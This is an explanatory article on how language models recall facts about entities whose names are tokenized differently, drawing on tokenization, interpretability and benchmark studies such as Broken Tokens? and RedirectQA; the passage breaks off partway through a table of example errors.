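# How well language models recall facts when an entity's name is tokenized differently

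## How a name becomes tokens and how a model finds a fact about it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its input is a sequence of *tokens* rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, produces these tokens by splitting text into whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, while the names of people and places are often split into several.

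The model also learns facts from its training text, and *factual recall* is its ability to answer questions from those facts without consulting a document. Recall normally starts from a name, and the same name can reach the model as many different token sequences, because a user has mistyped it or left out the capital, or because a program has split the same letters into tokens at different points. The model may fail to recall some facts after such changes. When it does answer, it is harder to tell whether it has reached the same internal state for the entity or found the fact another way.

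### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use a tokenizer built on byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it from a data-compression algorithm so that a translation system with a limited vocabulary could handle rare words, many of which are names. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds that symbol to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps a set number of times. The result is a vocabulary and an ordered list of merges, none of which crosses a word boundary.

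Their toy example has four training words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". With a dot for the end of a word, the procedure learns four merges in this order: `r` and `·` become `r·`, `l` and `o` become `lo`, `lo` and `w` become `low`, `e` and `r·` become `er·`. To cut up the unseen word "lower", the tokenizer splits it into characters and replays the list:

`l o w e r ·` → `l o w e r·` → `lo w e r·` → `low e r·` → `low er·`

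A tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always splits the same string into the same tokens, called the string's *canonical tokenization*. The vocabulary also contains smaller pieces that can spell the same string. For example, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "Hawaii" into `_Hawai` and `i`, where the underscore stands for the space before the word. The pieces `_`, `H`, `a`, `w`, `ai`, `i` spell the same text, though this second split is an illustration, not the output of any tokenizer.

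*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents a string's possible tokenizations as a graph. Each node is a position in the string, each edge is a vocabulary token that spans two positions, and every path from start to end is a valid tokenization. The number of paths grows exponentially with the string's length. Under Llama 2's vocabulary, the word "Tokens" has 52, and the paper's abstract has more than 10<sup>267</sup>. A model usually assigns nearly all of a string's probability to the canonical tokenization, but there are exceptions. For one rare word, Geh and colleagues found 0.0004 of the probability on the canonical `Hyp, nop, atu, rist` and 0.9948 on `Hyp, no, patu, rist`. The canonical tokenization is the one that the merge list produces, so it may not follow the parts of the word or be the one with the highest probability under the model.

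### Two kinds of change

A *re-segmentation* splits the same characters into different tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines this formally. Let T(x) be the set of all valid tokenizations of a string x, and let t<sub>c</sub> be the canonical one. A re-segmentation, or non-canonical tokenization, is any t in T(x) with t ≠ t<sub>c</sub>. Every member of T(x) decodes to the same string, so any difference in the model's output must come from the tokenization.

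A *name variant* is a different string for the same entity, which the tokenizer splits in its usual canonical way. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of these from Wikipedia's redirect pages for *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. "J M Coetzee" lacks the full stops of "J. M. Coetzee", "Stan Covaleski" is a common misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski, and "NYT" stands for *The New York Times*. Pelé is also called Edson Arantes do Nascimento, which shares almost no letter sequences with "Pelé".

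Typos count as name variants, although they may look like only a tokenization problem. A typo changes the string itself, and the tokens change as a result.

| Change | Before | After | Same string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts moved | "Hawaii": `_Hawai`, `i` | "Hawaii": `_`, `H`, `a`, `w`, `ai`, `i` (illustrative) | yes |
| Lower-case initial | "Hawaii": `_Hawai`, `i` | "hawaii": `_ha`, `w`, `ai`, `i` | no |
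| Missing space | "Star Wars": `_Star`, `_Wars` | "StarWars": `_Star`, `W`, `ars` (illustrative) | no |
| Typing error, with the toy merges above | "lower": `low`, `er·` | "liwer": `l`, `i`, `w`, `er·` | no |

The last row shows why one wrong letter changes the tokenization so much. The tokenizer can form `low` only after merging "l" and "o" into `lo`. Replacing the "o" with an "i" prevents both merges, so two tokens become four. A missing space changes the tokens for a different reason: the token `_Wars` includes the space before the word, so it no longer matches the text without that space.

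Re-segmented names and name variants also differ in whether the model has seen them in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Broken Tokens?* that a model whose tokenizer always returns the canonical sequence never sees a re-segmented input in training. Some developers do train with random merges left out, so their models are an exception. Aliases and common misspellings, by contrast, occur in ordinary text, so the model may have read "NYT" many times next to facts about the newspaper.

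### The parts of the model

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads it and adds to it. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector for token i after layer ℓ is

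$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward block, or MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions, and it moves it in one direction, from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of *MLP neurons*, and Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe each neuron as a pair of vectors: one detects a pattern in the residual stream, the other writes an output back into it.

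The one-way flow explains why so much of the research concerns the *final name token*, the last token of the name. At "Space" in "Space Needle" the model cannot yet have settled on the Seattle tower, because "Space Jam" and "Space Station" begin the same way. Only at the last token is the whole name available. (The rule has exceptions. Feucht and colleagues point out that the first pieces of "The Eiffel Tower" may already be enough.)

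Researchers use two kinds of intervention to find out which parts of a model affect its answer. In *activation patching*, they copy an internal activation from one run of the model into another and see whether the answer changes. In *ablation*, they remove a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average value.

### The standard account of recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every activation. In a second run, they added random noise to the vectors of the name's tokens, which tends to lower the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run, at one position and one layer. The indirect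 effect of that activation is the probability of the right answer with the restoration minus the probability without it.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation, at the final name token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention contributions recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers take an encoding of the subject as input and output the subject's properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

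A year later, Geva and colleagues traced where the information travels in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (6 billion parameters). They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. When they blocked attention from the last position of the prompt to the name in a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which carries the relation ("is owned by", "plays"), lowered it by 35% to 45%, in earlier layers.

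They also projected the vector at the final name token onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The share of these tokens that were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia paragraphs about it, rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Averaging the starting vectors of a name's tokens (`Piet`, `ro`, `Men` and `nea` for Pietro Mennea) and scoring the result in the same way gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J across all subjects. Most of what the model associates with a subject must therefore come from the layers, and ablation suggested that the early MLPs were the main source.

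Their account has three steps. Early MLPs enrich the final name token with many attributes of the subject, the relation moves to the last position of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The two papers disagree on whether the early or the middle MLPs contribute most, but they agree that facts become available at the final name token. If so, any harm from changing a name occurs, or is repaired, at or before that token. Neither paper compared two forms of the same name, and both used models that are small by 2026 standards.

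### What happens at the final name token

Feucht and colleagues tested whether the vector at that position still contains the tokens of the name. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token or a nearby one from the residual stream. The probes did well on most tokens. At the final token of a known name, however, they failed after the early layers and could recover neither the preceding tokens nor the final token itself. The same happened at the final tokens of ordinary words split into several tokens. Feucht and colleagues call this *token erasure* and interpret it as a trace of *detokenization*, the process by which early layers combine the pieces of a word or name into one representation. Later experiments follow that process layer by layer.

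Erasure is consistent with different spellings leading to the same representation, since a vector that has lost its token information could have come from several token sequences. But it is weak evidence, because a failed linear probe shows only that the information is no longer linearly encoded. The results also varied between models. When Feucht and colleagues used erasure to identify word-like units in Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or named entities, compared with 5% from Llama-3-8b.

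*Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines the lookup more closely. The team prompted Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, with one worked example (Tiger Woods, golf) and then an athlete's name. It kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model put more than half of its probability on the right sport. This selection guarantees that the full model is right about all 1,500, though some of its answers were probably lucky guesses.

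The team then cut the model down piece by piece. Patching from athletes in other sports led to one attention head in layer 16 that reads the sport from the final name token. With everything from that layer on replaced by a simple linear readout, accuracy was still 98%. Averaging out all attention from layer 2 upward did only slight harm, whereas ablating attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. For a name of exactly two tokens, what remains is short enough to describe in full:

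1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the position of the surname, where the two are in effect added together.
2. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation of the athlete.
3. A linear readout gives the sport.

Google DeepMind reports that this reduced model gives the right sport for 86% of the filtered athletes. The middle step has to depend on the combination of first name and surname, because "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should lead to basketball and "Michael Duncan" need not. The team could not explain how the five MLP layers do this. Its simplest hypothesis was that single neurons each detect a pairing of first name and surname and output everything known about that person. This hypothesis failed because the layers depended on one another's output, and mostly different neurons mattered for each of nine facts about Michael Jordan.

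This mechanism takes as input the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. If "Jordan" is split into three tokens or misspelled, that sum no longer arrives at layer 2. To recall the fact, the model must then either rebuild something close to the sum elsewhere or use some other computation. The athlete study didn't alter any names, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

### Shared and separate routes

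The rest of the evidence bears on these two hypotheses. Under the *shared route* hypothesis, different forms of a name lead to the same *entity representation*, an internal activation pattern that stands for the entity, and the model retrieves the fact from there. Under the *separate routes* hypothesis, each form has its own path to the fact, which the model learned from text that used that form. Intermediate cases are also possible. Forms that differ by a letter might share a representation while aliases do not, or two forms might share a path for only some facts. Nishida and colleagues favour an intermediate view, in which recall depends partly on the particular string.

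The separate-routes hypothesis is less plausible for re-segmentations, because a model that saw only one of 52 ways to split a word in training is unlikely to have learned a path for each. If the model still recalls the fact when the word is split differently, some more general process must combine the pieces. Recall from an alias doesn't imply this, because the model may have read the fact next to the alias.

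The hypotheses predict different errors. If a variant leads to the shared representation, the model should recall every fact that it can recall under the usual name, and if the variant doesn't lead there, the model should recall none of them. Separate routes would give patchier results. For example, the model might recall a footballer's birthplace under his full name but his club only under his nickname. Nishida and colleagues set out another test, based on training frequency. The names look independent if accuracy depends only on how often the particular string occurs, but they are coupled if it also depends on how often the entity occurs under all its names. A raw accuracy score cannot distinguish the hypotheses, because a misspelling that never reaches the shared representation and an alias whose own route never formed both produce a wrong answer.

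If two forms of a name share a route to the fact, their internal representations should be far apart in the first layers but close together at the final name token by the time attention extracts the attribute. If the routes are separate, the representations should still be far apart at that token and become similar only near the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. If the routes are partly shared, two names of one person should be closer at the final name token than the names of two different people, but still distinguishable. The comparison with other people is essential because the representations of two baseball players will be somewhat similar whatever their names.

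Interventions give the clearest test of whether different names for a person share a route to the same fact. If they do, an ablation that destroys recall for "Barack Obama" should also destroy it for his other names, and a fact edited under one name should change under the others. If the routes are separate, the ablation or edit should affect only the targeted name. If they are partly shared, the effect should carry over to some names or some facts. Patching results are easier to misread. Suppose a researcher copies the activation at the final name token from a run with a misspelled name into a run with the correct name, and the model still gives the right answer. Later layers can evidently use the copied activation, but this doesn't establish a shared route, because two separate routes could each produce a usable activation.

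## Question answering when the same text is cut into different tokens

Zheng and colleagues tested how well Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct answer re-segmented questions. All three models have seven or eight billion parameters and are *instruction-tuned*, meaning that their developers first trained a *base model* to continue ordinary text, then trained it further on instructions paired with suitable responses.

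Each model answered questions from 20 benchmarks under its canonical tokenization and two others. On average, Qwen kept 93.4% of its canonical score when the input was randomly re-segmented and 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Llama kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 73.1% and 62.0%. These averages include mathematics, common sense and reading comprehension, so they don't measure factual recall alone.

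### Random and character-level tokenization

Character-level tokenization uses no token longer than a single character. For English text this is practically the finest split possible.

The random method starts from the canonical tokens and splits each one into smaller tokens from the vocabulary, choosing with equal probability among all the valid splits. To keep the choice even, the algorithm first counts the ways to finish a token from each position in it. Let W(i) be the number of valid splits of the characters from position i to the end of the token, with W = 1 at the end itself. Then

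$$W(i) = \sum_j W(j)$$

where the sum runs over every later position j such that the characters between i and j form a vocabulary token. From position i the algorithm moves to position j with probability W(j)/W(i).

The weights make each valid split of a token equally likely. In the toy vocabulary from the byte-pair example, the token `er·` has three valid splits: `er·` whole, `e` + `r·`, and `e` + `r` + `·`. Two of them begin with `e`, so the algorithm picks `e` with probability 2/3 and the whole token with probability 1/3. After `e`, it chooses between `r` and `r·` with equal probability, so each of the three splits has probability 1/3. The token `low` also has three splits, so "lower" has nine tokenizations.

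This method only adds cuts, so the boundary between `low` and `er·` stays where it was, and some tokens remain whole by chance. A randomly re-segmented name may therefore keep large parts of its canonical tokenization, while a name split into single characters keeps almost none.

### Scores on factual questions

In four of the benchmarks, the model must supply facts without being given a document. TriviaQA uses general-knowledge questions, and JeopardyQA uses clues from the American quiz show. Zheng and colleagues describe WikidataQA only as completing factual statements, and they cite BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests. A Hugging Face dataset, *qa wikidata zero shot sampled*, appears to come from the same BIG-bench task. Its items include "Addis Ababa is capital of" (Ethiopia), "The instrument of Buck Owens is" (guitar) and "The team position of Andy Messersmith is" (pitcher).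 If WikidataQA's items are similar, it is the closest of the four to a test of recall from a name, because each statement contains little besides an entity and a relation.

It is less clear what the fourth benchmark, TOFU, contains. The appendix to *Broken Tokens?* describes it both as general world knowledge and as the "retain set" of TOFU, but the retain set asks about invented authors who do not appear in an ordinary model's training data. Maini, Feng and colleagues designed the benchmark in *TOFU* (2024) to test whether a model can forget selected training data. A separate part, World Facts, covers real general knowledge and has 117 questions according to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025). The published scores probably come from World Facts, since 77.8%, 82.1% and 82.9% match 91, 96 and 97 correct answers out of 117.

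| Benchmark | Model | Canonical | Random | Character-level | Share kept at character level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikidataQA | Qwen | 81.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 89% |
| | Llama | 78.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 77% |
| | OLMo | 73.2 | 44.4 | 41.0 | 56% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 70.0 | 69.0 | 66.2 | 95% |
| | Llama | 76.6 | 66.8 | 63.0 | 82% |
| | OLMo | 70.0 | 47.8 | 35.2 | 50% |
| JeopardyQA | Qwen | 49.4 | 43.8 | 41.4 | 84% |
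| | Llama | 43.6 | 41.4 | 33.4 | 77% |
| | OLMo | 42.6 | 21.0 | 18.4 | 43% |
| TOFU | Qwen | 77.8 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 98% |
| | Llama | 82.1 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 101% |
| | OLMo | 82.9 | 70.1 | 59.0 | 71% |

Character-level input lowered scores on WikidataQA by 9.0 points for Qwen, 18.0 for Llama and 32.2 for OLMo. Random re-segmentation lowered OLMo's score by almost as much, 28.8 points. Small differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, if TOFU has 117 questions, Llama's gain of 1.7 points under random re-segmentation amounts to two questions.

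Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models are generally more robust, because the three models rank in the same order on average accuracy and average retention. The factual benchmarks fit this conclusion less well. Qwen and OLMo both scored 70.0 on TriviaQA with canonical input, but with character-level input Qwen scored 66.2 and OLMo 35.2. On TOFU, OLMo had the highest canonical score and the lowest character-level score. A model's factual recall under normal conditions is therefore a poor predictor of its recall when the tokens change.

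Answers to questions in the DROP benchmark depend on a passage in the prompt. With character-level input, OLMo kept 90% of its DROP score, Llama kept 94% and Qwen kept all of it. OLMo could evidently still read much of the spelled-out text, although it lost almost half of its score on WikidataQA. This suggests that character-level input harms recall more than reading. A model can often take an answer directly from a passage, but to recall a fact it must get from the name to something stored in its weights. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that also come with a passage, doesn't fit this pattern, since Llama's score fell from 86.2 to 69.0.

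All three models kept more of their score on short-answer benchmarks than on multiple-choice ones, even though guessing raises multiple-choice scores. Zheng and colleagues noticed that the models reply in normal tokens even when the question is in unusual ones, and they suspect that the later part of a reply benefits from the normally tokenized text before it. A model that starts its reply with "The capital of the Canton of Vaud is" could therefore recall Lausanne from the normally tokenized name it has just written. A right answer then wouldn't show that the re-segmented name had itself led to the entity representation. The published scores don't separate replies that repeat the name from replies that give the answer immediately.

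### Finer splits do more harm

The random and character-level tokenizations differ in how finely they divide the text. To study this directly, Zheng and colleagues used BPE-dropout, a variant of byte-pair encoding that skips each merge with probability p. At p = 0 it gives the canonical tokenization, and higher values give shorter tokens. They used nine values of p from 0.1 to 0.9 and grouped the results by *length ratio*, the number of tokens divided by the number in the canonical tokenization. If BPE-dropout skips the merge of `lo` and `w` in the toy example, "lower" becomes `lo`, `w`, `er·`, which is three tokens instead of two, a length ratio of 1.5.

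Performance generally fell as the length ratio rose, and the correlation across tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The gradual decline fits better with a general process for combining tokens, which becomes less reliable as the tokens get smaller, than with a process that recognizes only the canonical sequence. However, an average over many questions can hide abrupt failures on individual names.

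Finer tokens help with some tasks. Character-level input raised Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting the occurrences of a letter in a word, and from 68.6% to 82.9% on questions about what a piece of code does. In both tasks the prompt contains everything the model has to analyse, so we can learn little about recall from these gains.

### Garbled answers from base models

All the scores so far come from instruction-tuned models, and base models behave very differently. Zheng and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo-2 and of Tülu 3, a family built on Llama, on everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark split into single-character tokens. They measured spelling as the share of words in the reply that are among the 10,000 most common English words. The base models scored at most 0.317.

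One user prompt asked for a recipe for Canjeero to serve to guests at home. The base model's reply began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear tio hear that you enjoy haviin gauests". The reply is badly misspelled and contains no recipe, but it is about having guests, so it reflects some of the prompt's meaning.

Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example instructions and responses. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, found a similar jump at this stage when they gave OLMo-2 7B re-segmented programming problems. Performance on the same problems with standard tokenization also jumped, so part of their result may reflect better programming or instruction-following rather than greater tolerance of unusual tokens.

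To find out which feature of fine-tuning was responsible, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, and varied the procedure:

- With the standard procedure the model became robust, with a spelling score of 0.786 on character-level instructions.
- Normally only the response contributes to the training signal. When the instruction contributed as well, the model still became robust.
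- Replacing the chat format with the plain labels "Question" and "Answer" also preserved the effect.
- Joining instruction and response with no formatting between them destroyed it. The spelling score fell to 0.0698.
- Keeping the chat format but filling both turns with consecutive parts of a single response gave a spelling score of only 0.181.

The model apparently has to learn that the reply is a separate turn, written by someone else in answer to the instruction. Formatting alone isn't enough, since the base models in the earlier comparison also had the labels "Question" and "Answer" in their prompts and still wrote nonsense.

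### Unusual tokens as apparent misspellings

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models can recover the meaning of re-segmented text but process it as if it were full of misspellings. A base model continues text in the same style, so it produces more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the instruction is written.

One experiment used 500 common English words to test the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. In the first, the model had to repeat a word tokenized letter by letter, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so they recognized the words almost equally well. In the second, the model saw a correctly spelled word split into characters next to a misspelled version in canonical tokens, and had to pick out the misspelling. The base model scored 48.2% and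 the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) investigates how a model's layers recognize words split into characters.

The repetition task is good evidence that a base model can identify a common word from its letters. The other result is more ambiguous, because a model would score about 50% either if it treated both options as misspelled, as the explanation requires, or if it couldn't judge the spelling of text in such an unfamiliar form. Zheng and colleagues gave no separate results for the names of people or places. These may be harder to recognize from their letters, since many are much rarer than the words on a list of common English vocabulary.

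A model that produces garbled output may still know the answer. Suppose a base model receives "The capital of Canton of Vaud is" split into single-letter tokens and writes "Laussaane". A scoring program that looks for "Lausanne" marks this as an error, although the model has found the right city. Researchers could better measure what a base model can recall from a re-segmented name by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones, or by examining its internal states. Zheng and colleagues didn't run their factual benchmarks on base models, so how much these models can still recall remains an open question.

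A model can also write fluently when its input is tokenized differently and still fail to recall facts. Instruction tuning largely stopped OLMo from producing garbled text on character-level input, but the model still recalled far fewer facts. Its replies to character-level instructions won 38.7% of AlpacaEval comparisons against its replies to the same instructions tokenized canonically, where equally good replies would win 50%. Its JeopardyQA score fell from 42.6 to 18.4.

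### Other languages

All of these tests were in English except two in Chinese, on which Qwen lost only two to four points when the text was split into characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, from July 2026, extends the comparison to 27 languages and six benchmarks. Its random method is broader than the one in *Broken Tokens?* because it draws from all valid tokenizations of the string, so it can move the canonical cuts as well as add new ones.

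| Instruction-tuned model | Average loss, random | Average loss, character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The losses are relative to each model's canonical score. Character-level input lowered scores more than random re-segmentation did for every model on every benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B was also in the English study, where it lost 12.3% and 20.6% on average, about half as much, though the comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ. None of the six benchmarks tests recall from names. In one, the model must extract the answer from a supplied passage, and another consists of mathematics problems. The nearest is probably Global-MMLU-Lite, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, on which character-level input lowered Llama's score by 35.0%, Gemma's by 18.7% and Qwen3's by 13.7%.

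Robustness varied widely between languages. On school science questions in English, Qwen3 stayed close to its accuracy with canonical tokenization even when the text was split very finely, but its accuracy declined more in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian. One possible reason is that re-segmented text is longer, so the study repeated the science test with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical ones. Accuracy hardly changed in English (88.0 to 87.9), but fell from 78.3 to 73.0 in Arabic and from 78.9 to 71.1 in Hungarian. Length can't explain losses like these, so moving the boundaries must also do some harm. But the average loss over the 24 languages in this comparison was only about 2.8 points, and a tokenization of nearly canonical length may leave most words unchanged, which would make this a mild test.

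Within English, questions were more likely to fail after re-segmentation if the canonical tokenizer already split their words into many pieces. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the canonical version was answered correctly, one extra token per word cut the odds of a right answer to about a third. Names are among the words that tokenizers split most, so questions about rare people and places may be especially vulnerable, but the study didn't examine names separately.

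The experiment hardly works for Qwen in some languages, because its tokenizer has so few longer tokens for Bengali, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu and several others that the canonical tokenization is already close to character level. By the study's estimate, a Gujarati sentence has on average about 13 valid tokenizations under Qwen's vocabulary and nearly 10<sup>60</sup> under Gemma's. Qwen3's accuracy in Gujarati fell only from 54.3 to 52.8 at character level, while Gemma's fell from 60.8 to 50.3. Qwen3 looks robust here mainly because its input barely changed. It normally receives a Gujarati name in small pieces, so it had all of its training to learn facts from names in that form.

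The same study fine-tuned Qwen3 on English science questions, with up to 30 copies of each question in different tokenizations. It presents this as an effective remedy, but the model became better at the questions while remaining almost as sensitive to their tokenization. In the best version, average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3 to 81.8 on canonical input and from 66.0 to 69.2 at character level. The relative loss at character level only shrank from 16.0% to 15.5%, and the loss under random re-segmentation didn't shrink at all. Because the training set had only 1,116 different questions, this is only weak evidence about a model that met varied tokenizations throughout its training.

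### Changing the name alone

Both studies re-segment the whole prompt, which is their main limitation. In "The team position of Andy Messersmith is", the words that specify the relation are split into unfamiliar tokens along with the player's name. If the answer is wrong, the model may have failed to identify Messersmith, or it may have identified him but misinterpreted the relation. The standard account of recall treats identifying the entity and interpreting the relation as separate steps, and a score for the whole question can't show which one failed.

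No published study appears to have re-segmented only the name in a factual question. A simple experiment would use four versions of each question: one with canonical tokens throughout, one with only the name re-segmented, one with only the other words re-segmented, and one with both re-segmented. If accuracy dropped as much when only the name was re-segmented as when the whole question was, re-segmenting the name would explain the drop. The model would have to answer in a single word so that it couldn't first write out the name in canonical tokens.

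It is hard to predict whether changing only the name's tokens would give higher or lower scores than those above. The question should be easier because the relation is left intact. But a prompt that is spelled out from beginning to end gives the model many words on which to adapt to the unusual format, while a single fragmented name in otherwise normal text gives it very few. Tests with aliases and misspellings change only the name, but they change its characters as well as its tokens.

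## The same fact asked under aliases, abbreviations and misspellings

Nishida and colleagues built a dataset called RedirectQA to measure how much recall depends on which name a question uses. Each fact appears under at least two names for the same entity, while the rest of the question and the correct answer stay the same. For example, Pythia-12B, a larger version of the model in the athlete study, correctly answers that David Guetta is a DJ, but answers "actor" when the question uses his pseudonym, Jack Back.

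Across the 13 models in the study, answers changed least after small differences in spelling and most under aliases and abbreviations.

### How RedirectQA varies the name

Each Wikipedia article has one title, and redirect pages send readers from other names to the same article. Editors sort many of these pages into categories such as "from birth names" or "from misspellings". Some redirects aren't alternative names. For example, the title of a book may lead to the article on its author. Nishida and colleagues therefore chose 33 common categories by hand and grouped them into three types.

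| Type | Variants | Some of the categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | birth names, pseudonyms, surnames, initialisms | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder |
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | accents added or removed, punctuation, other capitalisations | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | misspellings, miscapitalisations, incorrect names | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo |

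The dataset has 15,888 variants, some of which belong to more than one type. The *canonical name* is the article's title, and the term is unrelated to canonical tokenization.

The 14,672 facts come from Wikidata, a database of structured statements, and cover 16 relations such as occupation, sport and place of birth. Each variant is paired with the canonical name for the same fact.

Ten of the 13 models are base models with public training text: four sizes of Pythia, two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2. The other three are the instruction-tuned models Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

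Every prompt contains 15 solved examples before the question, one for each of the other relations and all with canonical names, to show the model that it should answer briefly. The locally run models could write at most 15 tokens, and only the first line counted. Models writing out a more familiar form of the name before answering may have complicated the tokenization tests, but these limits leave little room for that here.

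### How often the answer changes

A pair is *consistent* if the model answers correctly under both names or incorrectly under both, so a model that knew none of the facts would be perfectly consistent. Nishida and colleagues therefore separate the pairs by whether the model was right under the canonical name. This lets them check whether the model still recalls a fact under the variant when it was right under the canonical name, and whether it answers correctly under the variant when it was wrong under the canonical name.

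A pilot experiment that preceded RedirectQA added Wikipedia redirects to PopQA, an existing set of questions about entities, and tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs.

| Pilot on PopQA | Canonical name right | Canonical name wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Variant right | 4,285 | 608 |
| Variant wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 |

In this pilot, 23.7% of the pairs were inconsistent. But the model was wrong under both names in almost half of all pairs, and these count as consistent. Of the 7,106 pairs it answered correctly under the canonical name, it failed on 39.7% under the variant.

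In the main experiment, results were most consistent for spelling variants, least consistent for aliases and abbreviations, and generally in between for typical errors. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Long forms of a name did better than most other aliases, possibly because they often contain much of the usual name. Nishida and colleagues give separate results only for initialisms and long forms, not for misspellings or capitalisation. RedirectQA also splits changes of capitalisation between two types, counting "other capitalisations" as spelling variants and "miscapitalisations" as errors.

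Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones of the same family. Even GPT-4o-mini and the other instruction-tuned models changed some of their answers.

An earlier paper, *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2025), gives more exact rates. It introduced a smaller version of RedirectQA and tested only Pythia-12B, on 12,468 pairs, with 14 solved examples in the prompt.

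| Type of variant | Pairs with canonical name right | Variant also right | Variant right when canonical name wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases and abbreviations | 1,117 | 68.6% | 5.9% |
| Spelling variants | 3,028 | 84.2% | 5.8% |
| Typical errors | 181 | 71.3% | 4.0% |
| All | 4,303 | 79.8% | 5.8% |

With only 181 pairs for typical errors, the small difference between errors and aliases could easily be due to chance. The gap between errors and spelling variants is too large for that. It's also surprising, because a misspelling often changes no more letters than removing an accent does. The gap may exist because people often write names without accents, while any particular misspelling is rare. The two groups may also contain different kinds of questions.

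This version also compared short and long forms of names. The model kept 87.2% of its correct answers in one category and 63.3% in the other, but the paper's table and text assign these rates to opposite categories. The text gives the higher rate to long names, which matches the 2026 results, so the table's labels are probably swapped.

Average accuracy hides many of these changes. Over all 12,468 pairs, Pythia-12B was right 34.5% of the time with canonical names and 31.3% with variants. The model lost a fifth of the answers it had right under the canonical name, but its average fell by only about three percentage points because it answered some other questions correctly only under the variant. The tokenization studies mostly report averages, so re-segmentation may also change more individual answers than their scores suggest.

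But some of the changed answers may have little to do with names. A model that is unsure of a fact might change its answer after any small change to the question. Selecting pairs where the model's answer under the canonical name was correct also selects lucky guesses, which often won't be repeated under another name. Researchers could allow for this by measuring how often the answer changes when only the wording around the name differs. The 2026 dataset has two wordings of every question, but Nishida and colleagues used the second to repeat the comparison between names, with similar results.

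*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) compared differently phrased questions in four languages and found that the overall fluency of the question affected recall more than variation in the names did. However, the names varied as a by-product of machine translation, so the study tests the effect of names less directly than RedirectQA does.

### What the individual errors suggest

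The errors in a few published examples hint at what happens when a name fails. All of these answers come from Pythia-12B.

| Question | Canonical name | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | David Guetta: DJ (right) | Jack Back: actor (wrong) |
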